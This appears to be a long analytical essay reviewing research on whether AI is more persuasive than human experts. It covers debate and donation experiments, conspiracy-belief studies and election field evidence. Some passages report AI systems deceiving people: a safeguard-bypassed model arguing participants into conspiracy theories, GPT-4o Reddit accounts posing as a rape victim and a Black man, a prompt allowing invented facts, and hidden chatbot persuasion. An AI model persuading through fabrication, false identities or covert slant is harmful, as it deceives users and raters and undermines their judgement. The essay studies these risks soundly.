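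One reply to the sceptics is that Lyndon Johnson, as his biographer Robert Caro portrays him, plainly had extraordinary political talent. Johnson dominated the US Senate before he became president, so he succeeded in more than one role. A single example can't settle how common such talent is, but the sceptics' test of repeated success is also too strict. Politicians who win power tend to keep it for years and have no reason to start again elsewhere, so few would repeat their success even if skill mattered a great deal.

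The absence of spectacular successes in the history of persuasion is weak evidence about what one-on-one persuasion could do across a whole country, because history mostly records attempts to persuade crowds. A speech has to use the same words for everyone, so politicians often keep it vague enough for listeners to hear what they want. A politician who could spend fifteen minutes alone with every voter could talk about what that voter already believed and cared about, but no historical leader could do this for a whole country.

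The sales example even works against the sceptics, since a machine can find customers and approach them far more cheaply than a salesperson can.

### The difficulty of finding a persuasive message

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives a mathematical reason why persuasion takes people so much work. The paper models persuasion as choosing which facts to mention. The persuader has a set of true facts F and wants the listener to believe a claim E with probability at least p. The problem is to decide whether F has a subset R for which π(E | R) ≥ p, where π(E | R) is the probability the listener assigns to E after hearing R.

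Choosing the most persuasive set of facts is hard because each fact can change the meaning of the others. Suppose a company wants investors to believe that its drug works. Saying that most patients who took the drug recovered helps its case, until investors hear that most untreated patients recovered too. That second fact does less damage if the company adds that the untreated patients were much younger. The company therefore can't score each fact separately and mention the best ones. In the worst case it has to try the combinations, and 20 facts allow more than a million of them.

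Wojtowicz's theorem is that choosing persuasive facts is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Checking one combination of facts is easy, because the listener only has to work out what the selected facts imply. But nobody knows a quick method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

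The published proof has a gap. It relies on converting exact cover, a puzzle known to be hard, into a persuasion problem. The puzzle is to decide whether groups can be chosen from a list so that every person belongs to exactly one chosen group. However, the condition in the proof only ensures that everyone is in at least one chosen group and nobody is in all of them. For example, with three people and the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, no choice of groups puts each person in exactly one, but the matching persuasion problem can be solved by mentioning every fact.

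The theorem is still true, because it can be proved using a different puzzle. Suppose each fact rules out some possibilities that count against the claim, but also one that counts in its favour. The persuader must then rule out all the damaging possibilities with as few facts as possible, or too little support will be left. With suitably chosen probabilities, this is the same as set cover, the puzzle of finding the fewest groups that together include everyone. The standard form of set cover, which asks whether a given number of groups is enough, is also NP-complete.

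Wojtowicz treats human and AI persuaders alike, but a long search is a bigger obstacle for a slow searcher. To try every combination of 20 facts, a person who considered one combination a minute, without sleeping, would need two years, while a machine that considered a million a second would need one second. Speed doesn't remove the difficulty, though, because each extra fact doubles the number of combinations. The machine in this example is 60 million times faster, but in two years it could try every combination from a list only about 26 facts longer. With 60 facts it would need more than 36,000 years.

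Real persuaders seldom need the best combination of facts, and sometimes it is easy to find. If the facts are separate measurements and the claim is that their average is high, the persuader can report only the highest ones. A fast machine also gains little unless it can predict how a particular listener will react, because testing each combination on a real person would take minutes.

The theorem also assumes a listener who is easier to persuade than the one Mercier describes. This listener reasons perfectly about the facts on offer but never asks why the speaker chose those facts and left out others. A claim is therefore "easy to check" if this listener can easily confirm that the selected facts support it, even if the full set of facts would refute it. The rater who checked clause 12 of the lease but never read clause 31 made this kind of mistake.

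### Entrenched beliefs

Conspiracy theories seem like a good test of how hard people are to persuade, since believers can treat every denial as part of the plot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a language model instructed to argue against it. Belief in the theory fell on average by about 20 per cent of its starting level, and the fall lasted two months. A fall of that size would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 0 to 100 scale, so they would still think the theory more likely true than false.

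Mercier holds that people change their minds when they hear good enough arguments, so this result doesn't contradict him. It does refute the claim that facts cannot move entrenched beliefs, but he never made that claim. Believers could tell the model which evidence had convinced them and get a response to it, which isn't possible with a leaflet.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test for Mercier's view. It found that AI can also argue people into a conspiracy theory. The researchers used a model whose safeguards they had bypassed, and chose theories that each participant was unsure about. Afterwards, the model corrected its false claims in a second conversation. Because the participants started out undecided, they had few beliefs of their own to check the model's claims against. The experiment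 shows that vigilance can fail under those conditions, but not that the model could have converted firm disbelievers.

### Labels that identify AI

The evidence so far suggests that telling people an AI wrote a message makes little difference to its effect, although it should matter if people judge a message partly by its source. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which conversations with an AI weakened such beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they were told that its author was a human or an AI.

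The same researchers tried warning people in advance about AI-generated information. The warning lowered general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's claims afterwards did reduce it, but only the warning and correction together eliminated it.

Growing suspicious of AI may not be enough to protect people from being misled. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects people to trust models less if the models start spreading invented facts. He may be right, but the readers in these experiments did come to trust AI less, and the article still misled them. One possible reason is that readers can infer little about an article's accuracy from the fact that an AI wrote it. A label warning that this particular model had often been wrong about the same subject might work better.

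### A limit and the distance to it

Some sceptics think persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses than to chess, because its results depend so much on luck and on listeners who adapt. At noughts and crosses, even a perfect machine can only draw with a careful child. Chess also has a limit, which is perfect play, but machines beat world champions because the champions are far below it. Persuasion could likewise have a limit that people are far from reaching, but if the sceptics are right, AI would soon run out of room to improve.

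In Hackenburg's experiment on British policy questions, the AI systems beat even the elite debaters, so human persuaders clearly had not reached the limit of what persuasion could achieve. In the last weeks of an American general election, they seem to be at or near that limit, since even an organisation that could win 11 points in a primary achieved almost nothing. But the election experiments tested only the kinds of message that campaigns already use, so they can't rule out that something better would work.

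Mercier's account suggests why the limit on persuasion might differ so much from one question to another. A voter choosing between two famous candidates already has firm beliefs about both, can follow the arguments and knows which sources to distrust. Someone asking an AI an unfamiliar technical question may have no relevant beliefs, be unable to follow the explanation and have found the same AI right many times before. That person would have very little to check the answer against, so the limit could be far higher than any campaign experiment suggests.

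## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

The campaign experiments measured how far human persuaders could move voters, but not whether an AI would have moved them further. To find out, researchers have given people and AI the same positions to argue and compared how much each changed opinions. In the early comparisons, people and AI were about equally persuasive. In 2026, AI was more persuasive than expert persuaders in text conversations.

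### From a draw to a lead

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published by Anthropic in April 2024, was an early comparison. It used 56 claims on subjects where few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and collected arguments of about 250 words for each from people and from AI models. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again. The human arguments shifted ratings slightly more than those written by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

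The human writers were ordinary people competing for a bonus, so the draw is weak evidence about how AI compares with experts. The comparison also understated what the AI could do, because it averaged the AI's results over four instructions, whereas a real persuader would use whichever worked best. The most effective instruction allowed the model to invent facts and sources.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in ten-minute live debates against either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Without these details, GPT-4 did about as well as a person. When GPT-4 had them, the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent afterwards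 were 81 per cent higher than against a human who lacked them. An increase of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance to 64 per cent.

The researchers at first credited personalisation, because GPT-4 seemed to do significantly better with the personal details than without them. *Author Correction* (2026), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, reports a calculation error in that comparison. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07), so the details may not have helped. GPT-4 still had a lead over human opponents after the correction. Part of that lead came from participants becoming less attached to the side they were assigned to argue than they did against every other kind of opponent, where they tended to finish more attached to it than when they started.

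Other experiments from the same period had conflicting results. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet swayed people taking a quiz more than paid human persuaders did. *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2025) found that players in debate games considered AI agents less convincing than people.

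*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, including the GPT-4 debates and the quiz, with 17,422 participants in total. It measured the gap between AI and human persuaders in standard deviations so that studies with different scales could be averaged. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, the average gap would be half a point, and the upper end of the interval would be a little over two points.

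That average covers very different tests. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single message, and several used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Hölbling and his co-authors accounted for model, subject and format together, AI did better relative to human persuaders in conversations than in single messages. But this calculation estimates six numbers from twelve results, and it also ranks the GPT-3 models above the GPT-4 ones, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that it may be fitting noise.

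### Five groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to test AI against skilled persuaders who had strong reasons to try. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They released the results in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, and later narrowed the paper's title and conclusion to text-based dialogue.

Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Conversations could last up to ten turns, and participants could leave after the second. Each of the ten policies included a drawback, such as keeping the monarchy even though it costs taxpayers money. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. On these policies, they were instructed to rely on information, a strategy that earlier research had found most effective.

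The table describes the five groups of human persuaders. Effects are in points relative to the control group, and the last column shows how much further AI moved people.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 a conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
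| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 a conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 an hour, about £10 a conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice, coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

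For each conversation, persuaders earned £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50. Few people who argue about politics online have a comparable incentive.

The selected laypeople came from a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth and measured them on new conversations, so that luck in the tournament could not inflate their scores. The selected group did 2.5 points better than people chosen at random. Better pay and more practice may explain part of this difference, but it is some evidence that persuasion is a skill, which some sceptics doubt.

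The debaters, who included four world champions, voted to choose the policies that every group would argue. They beat the random laypeople by 3.6 points, but AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points in a model that combines AI's results across three studies. Compared only with the AI conversations in their own study, the debaters were 6.0 points behind.

The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did no better than the selected laypeople. Their experience of asking people for donations may not have helped them much when typing about government policy.

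No individual persuader clearly beat AI. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, four points below AI's average in the same analysis. However, debaters in the first study held only about 18 conversations each, too few to measure one person precisely, so the statistical model pulled each person's estimate toward their group's average. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above AI's by a statistically significant margin. If everyone had been as persuasive as AI, chance alone would have produced about 16. These results make it unlikely that the sample included a debater as persuasive as AI, but they can't rule out that a rare figure like L. Ron Hubbard, whom a survey platform would be unlikely to recruit, could match it.

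AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy, partly because they had more room to move, since someone who starts at 90 can rise by at most 10. The lead was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

### Slowing the AI down

In the first study, a human debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The AI's lead might therefore have come from how much text it could produce in a given time. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by trying to improve the humans and, separately, restricting the AI.

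Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions meant to make them more persuasive. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had shifted the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written instead at any point in those conversations. Coaching raised their effect by an estimated 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it may have made no difference.

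To restrict the AI, the researchers delayed its replies by an average of about 92 seconds and told it to write about as much as the debaters had. Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day. The next target was (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations already collected. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words halfway through and the debaters' average was 51, its next target would be 42 words, which would bring its final average to 51.

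The capped AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The uncapped AI beat the capped one by 4.2 points. Software assigned participants at random, so the cap must have caused that difference. But the cap changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A participant who had to wait a minute and a half for 50 words may simply have lost interest.

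The tie is consistent with the GPT-4 debates, where the AI's messages were also short. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, less than its human opponents wrote, and without personal details it was about as persuasive as they were.

The chat software also slowed the human persuaders in ways that everyday messaging would not. They could not paste text, because the researchers wanted to keep out AI-written replies, and they could not type while waiting for an answer. The revised paper acknowledges that this may have put people at a disadvantage. AI's lead might be smaller against a campaign worker who could paste prepared paragraphs, although that worker would still have to find the right one in under a second to match the AI's speed.

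### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think that writing quickly and at length helped AI mainly by letting it fit more facts into each conversation. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation, was about 37 for the uncapped AI and 12 for the capped one. Coaching raised the debaters' claim density by about 1.6, or 54 per cent, which implies an increase from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5.

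The researchers compared claim density with persuasive effect across 13 conditions, each a particular group of people or version of an AI. Conditions that averaged more claims shifted opinion further, and each doubling in the number of claims went with roughly the same increase in effect. Claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in effect between conditions. The pattern also held among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone.

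Such a close correlation across 13 averages would rarely arise by chance. But it can't show that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the conditions with more claims also differed in other ways. AI's messages were longer, arrived faster and may have been better organised. The same correlation would appear if people were persuaded by detailed explanations that also happened to contain many facts.

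When the researchers analyzed individual conversations and controlled for the number of claims, it made little difference whether the persuader was human or AI. This is consistent with claims explaining AI's lead, but the researchers had not randomly assigned the number of claims. An interested listener might ask more questions, hear more claims in reply and also be more willing to change their mind.

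Participants' ratings of their partners also suggest that they missed the information more than the social side of the conversation. The cap lowered their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by about half as much.

By rough arithmetic, the claim-density account fits the effect of coaching better than it fits the capped AI's result. The AI made 37 claims to the debaters' 3, which is about three and a half doublings. It led them by 4.6 or 6.0 points, depending on the comparison, or about a point and a half per doubling. At that rate, coaching should have added slightly less than one point, which is close to what the researchers estimated. But the capped AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, so it should have beaten them by about two points. It tied with them,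 and a two-point lead lies just outside the interval.

The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way. They may have chosen more relevant facts, or listeners may have responded to something a count of claims doesn't measure. A better test would keep the messages the same length and randomly vary how many facts they contain.

### Inaccurate claims

The researchers used software to extract the fact-checkable claims from each conversation and check them by web search. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

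Participants barely noticed when claims were inaccurate. The correlation between inaccurate claims and a participant's sense of having been lied to was 0.05, which means inaccuracy accounted for only 0.25% of the variation in how deceived participants felt.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, interpreted claim density optimistically, calling fact-based persuasion "good news for human reasonableness". He argued that if persuasion requires evidence, what people can be persuaded of will depend on what can reasonably be claimed about the world. This is reassuring as long as listeners can tell true evidence from false. If they can't, a persuader can fill the same conversation with invented figures, as the most successful instruction in Anthropic's 2024 study allowed.

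The result is also evidence against Hugo Mercier's view that people routinely check what others tell them, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Most people can't check a figure about state pensions against anything they know, and in a paid survey they have little reason to look it up. Some may have noticed an error without feeling lied to, since an honest speaker can get a number wrong. The software that checked the claims will also have made mistakes, which would weaken any correlation.

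The 0.05 concerns participants' sense of having been lied to, not their judgement of particular answers, so it is not a wrong-acceptance rate. A participant could feel no deception and still reject half of what they heard. But people who check an AI's work often rely on a feeling that something is off to decide what to look up, and in these conversations that feeling would have been a very poor guide.

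### Giving away real money

People can change their opinions about policy without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or a chatbot that discussed something unrelated. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

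Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 10.8 pence, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

The researchers describe the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers (17.2 pence to 6.4). The AI's lead is well established, but the ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. The AI would have been only about a third more effective at the top of that range, and many times more effective near the bottom.

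The canvassers' usual work was also quite different. Appco's team had raised its £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. People have more reason to be careful with £36 of their own money than with a £1 bonus they have just received. The experiment shows that AI's advantage extends from opinions to small donations, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the AI could have persuaded those 22,583 people to give what they gave.

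### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back. The median time since their conversations was ten months for participants in the first two studies, and five months for those who had discussed policy with the canvassers' group or with the AI in the same experiment. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4.

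AI's effect shrank to about a seventh of its original size and the human effect to about a twentieth, so AI's lead fell from 5.6 points to 1.5. When participants in the donation study received a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up (publicly committed to it before collecting the data), but they analysed it with the models they had registered for the original studies. People also chose whether to return, and those who did may not have been typical. Even so, these limitations can't easily explain such a large fall. In contrast, the conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories had an effect that lasted two months. That study took its measurements sooner, and it dealt with whether something had happened. On a policy question, people also have to weigh one value against another,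 and they may return to their usual weighting once they forget the facts they heard.

The fading matters less the sooner a person acts. A voter persuaded in spring may well have returned to their old opinion by an autumn election. A rater comparing two AI answers chooses within minutes, and the choice stays in the training data after the rater has forgotten both answers.

### Expert level, in text

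In text conversations with strangers, AI meets the expert bar for superhuman persuasion but not the highest one. Clark called the June results definitive, which is fair for text. But the researchers were right to narrow their title, because they did not test speech, face-to-face meetings or persuaders the listener already knew and trusted. A good canvasser or politician may depend on all of these.

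The experiments give some support to Altman's forecast of superhuman persuasion, since the best available human persuaders lost even though they chose the subjects, prepared for weeks and competed for large bonuses. They give less support to his claim that AI would reach this level before it became superhuman at general intelligence. AI seems to have won largely by recalling relevant information and writing it down quickly, which are useful skills in most intellectual work. Nothing in the experiments suggests that persuasion is a separate ability that developed early, and they did not measure general intelligence for comparison.

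Sceptics can point out that slowing the AI to human speed removed its lead, that most of its effect was gone within months, and that participants were paid for their attention. But they have mostly stopped disputing the laboratory result. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, grants that AI is superhuman at persuasion on paper, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that it has become very good. Both doubt that this will give AI much influence outside a study, where nobody has to keep listening.

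## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary life

A persuader's total influence depends on how many people listen, how much each person's views change and how long the change lasts. Paid experiments can measure how much views change, but not how many people would listen without being paid.

### Voters in three countries

The best reason to expect the results to carry over comes from experiments on real election campaigns. Lin, Rand and colleagues had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. According to *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP news report published by Vanguard, the chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, they moved supporters of the opposing candidate by up to 10 points. About one in 25 American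 participants changed how they said they would vote, compared with roughly one in ten in the other two countries.

In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), David Rand said the conversations lasted about six minutes and had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. This is consistent with earlier experiments in which American campaign advertisements moved candidate ratings by a little over one point. So AI can shift opinions even about two very famous candidates, at least for a while.

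About a third of the American effect remained after a month, which would be a little over one point. The researchers recruited participants on gig-work platforms and told them they would be talking to an AI. Rand cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as votes. Chatbots were far less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts, so much of the effect probably depends on people being willing to read the evidence.

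### Attention and cost

Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. He cites the largest experiment, in which more than 42,000 British participants talked to 19 models and their views moved about 10 points on average. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more effective than single written messages, so a persuader who can't get a conversation can still achieve roughly two-thirds of the effect, provided that people read the message.

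*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for attention by separating whether people receive a message from whether they accept it. It combines two survey experiments with a simulation of real campaigning. In the published version, which Simon cites, persuading one voter cost $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is useful, but traditional methods are still easier to expand.

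The estimate may also overstate how persuasive AI is in ordinary life. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* points out that participants knew they were talking to an AI in a scientific study, which may have made it seem neutral. A voter who knows that a candidate is paying for the chatbot has more reason to be suspicious.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in surveys. However, one of its comparisons was between a whole conversation and a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Some of AI's lead may come from getting more of the participants' time, and a campaign would have to get that time without paying people for it.

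Campaigns used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 American midterm elections. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Marty Santalucia, a partner at a Democratic firm, said the firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 per 100 texts. Suppose those conversations worked as well as the ones in the American experiment and changed one voting intention in 25. The firm would have gained about 1,400 voters, or one for every 2,100 texts. If each text cost three cents, that would be about $64 a voter, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues estimated. AI persuasion can therefore be affordable even when low response rates keep the number of people it persuades very small.

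Companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 per cent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the wording of the question. Researchers at Princeton asked 160 ChatGPT users in five states to ask it election questions from their own accounts. ChatGPT openly recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When it could draw on memory of earlier conversations, its answers leaned slightly toward the user's own party. Simon's attention bottleneck limits a campaign or a foreign government much more than it limits OpenAI, whose users come to it with questions.

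### Persuasion that people did not expect

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the canvassing research and the cost estimates, tested how much a slanted chatbot could change the views of an audience it already had. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

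Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, hidden persuasion shifted responses by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

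This is the closest test so far of the accident that worried Altman in 2025, in which one widely used model slowly convinces people of something. The result is reassuring, but less so than the gap between the two numbers suggests, because the effect of the hidden persuasion depended on how often economic policy came up as well as on how well the chatbot argued. Most people probably ask about recipes and spreadsheets far more often. A chatbot slanted on a subject its users raised every day might change their views more.

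A one-point effect could matter if a single chatbot moved all its users in the same direction, since some referendums are closer than that. But if Kalla's three groups were about equal in size, chance alone could easily have produced a one-point difference, so the true effect could be zero.

Researchers from Zurich got a very different result when they had GPT-4o post from several anonymous accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, without telling users about the test. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. Contractors who rated the quality of GPT-4o's arguments in an OpenAI test had placed it at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the difference as a sign that ordinary experiments understate what models can do.

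Nobody paid these Reddit users to listen, so the result is more relevant to ordinary life than most, but it is still weak evidence. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash. People who post on the forum say they are open to changing their minds, so the accounts didn't have to persuade a reluctant audience. The usual measure of success there is an award that a user gives to a persuasive reply, not a shift in opinion relative to a control group. The two percentiles also aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's contractors were rating the quality of arguments.

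The accounts also lied about who they were. One pretended to be a rape victim, and another posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Such claims can persuade because readers trust personal experience, so the ranking doesn't show how well GPT-4o argued. Linch replies that the deception makes the test more realistic, because the people and systems most worth worrying about will lie too. That is a fair point about how much harm AI could do, but it doesn't help establish whether AI argues better than people, because the human users it competed with were presumably mostly honest.

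### Opinions and actions

A change of opinion matters less if it doesn't affect what someone does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments in which an AI tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something neutral.

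AI changed both opinions and behaviour, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. An AI that could choose freely among all the strategies increased signing by 23.7 points.

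Correlations based on so few versions are very imprecise. The standard formula gives 95 per cent intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong link is still possible. The best evidence that opinion and action differ is that opinions moved mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. This means that in many cases the AI was getting people to act on a view they already held.

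This finding weakens the case for applying the results of opinion experiments to ordinary life, including most of the 2026 comparison in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters. An AI that is better at changing minds may not be better at getting people to vote. But the finding doesn't support the sceptics either, because an experiment that measures only opinions would miss a campaign's success in getting its own supporters to act. The researchers add that they paid participants for their attention and that signing a petition takes little effort.

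### Missing effects in 2026

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its influence should be visible by now, but he looked and found almost no sign of it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending and lost heavily. He reasons that successful AI persuasion would have produced a late swing toward the Republicans that the polls partly missed, but the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

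His explanation is close to Simon's. People in experiments volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, while a canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door.

The advertisements are poor evidence about the ability the experiments measured. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes one that showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Researchers and strategists found that many of the advertisements altered real images or showed scenes too absurd to believe. Talarico won, but his win is weak evidence about what would have happened if an AI had discussed policy with undecided Texans for ten minutes.

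The polls are weak evidence too. They can miss by four points for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Democrats also used AI persuasion, including the 35,000 text conversations. Even if those conversations had won the Democrats 1,400 votes, no poll would have detected the gain.

Linch also gives more weight to what is visible in the world than to the experiments, and divides persuasive ability into four tiers:

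- the median human
- the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales
- the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion
- genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than any of these in several important ways

Linch's best guess is that AI persuades better than the median human but worse than the median professional. The experiments suggest the upper end of that range or higher, but Linch considers them limited and contrived, and thinks a professional-level persuader would have had more effect on the world than AI appears to have had. The definition of persuasion also includes holding attention, building relationships and spreading new ideologies. AI could therefore beat expert debaters in text and still fall short of a median professional overall, because a professional also has to get people to listen.

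Professional campaigners have almost no measurable effect late in a general election, so an AI that matched them would have almost none either. The quiet midterms are evidence that no AI is both far more persuasive than professionals and already reaching most voters, but they don't help much in deciding whether AI is slightly better or slightly worse than a professional.

Models have improved quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics. Tadepalli asks whether this progress will extend to "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to check, such as AI research. He considers persuasion a rare fuzzy task on which real events can show whether the test results were misleading. He thinks they were, and he takes this as a warning about other fuzzy tasks.

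The warning is reasonable for tests, which can leave out the hardest part of a job, but it is weaker as a prediction about research. Tadepalli says AI failed because people didn't listen, whereas a manager who gives an AI a research task will read the result. People who grade AI output will read it too, because that is their job.

### Slow adoption, poor detection or weakness

AI persuasion could have no visible effect because few people use it yet, because its effects are hard to detect, or because it doesn't work well outside experiments. There is some evidence for each. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements was only about $50,000 in 2024, and Katie Harbath, a consultant, told CBS News she thought campaigns were still experimenting with AI texting. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, warned that some attempts to influence the midterms may not have come to light.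 The slant in ChatGPT's answers would also be hard to see in an election result, because it pushed Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. But slow adoption can't explain the small effect in Kalla's experiment, because everyone in the stealth group had the chatbot. Comparison with the control group should also have revealed any large effect.

A campaign could distinguish between these explanations with an experiment on voters who reply to its texts. Software would randomly connect each voter to a persuasive chatbot or to one that only asked neutral questions, and a seemingly unrelated survey would ask about their vote some weeks later. If the persuasive chatbot still gained about 4 points, AI would persuade people who weren't paid to take part, and limited use or reach would explain the lack of visible effects. If it gained nothing, AI persuasion would be weak outside paid studies,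 at least by text. If campaigns then used a successful chatbot on millions of voters, and experiments kept finding a 4-point gain that analysts did not see in the election results, the problem would be detection. Adding a group who texted with human volunteers would show whether AI was also more persuasive than people.

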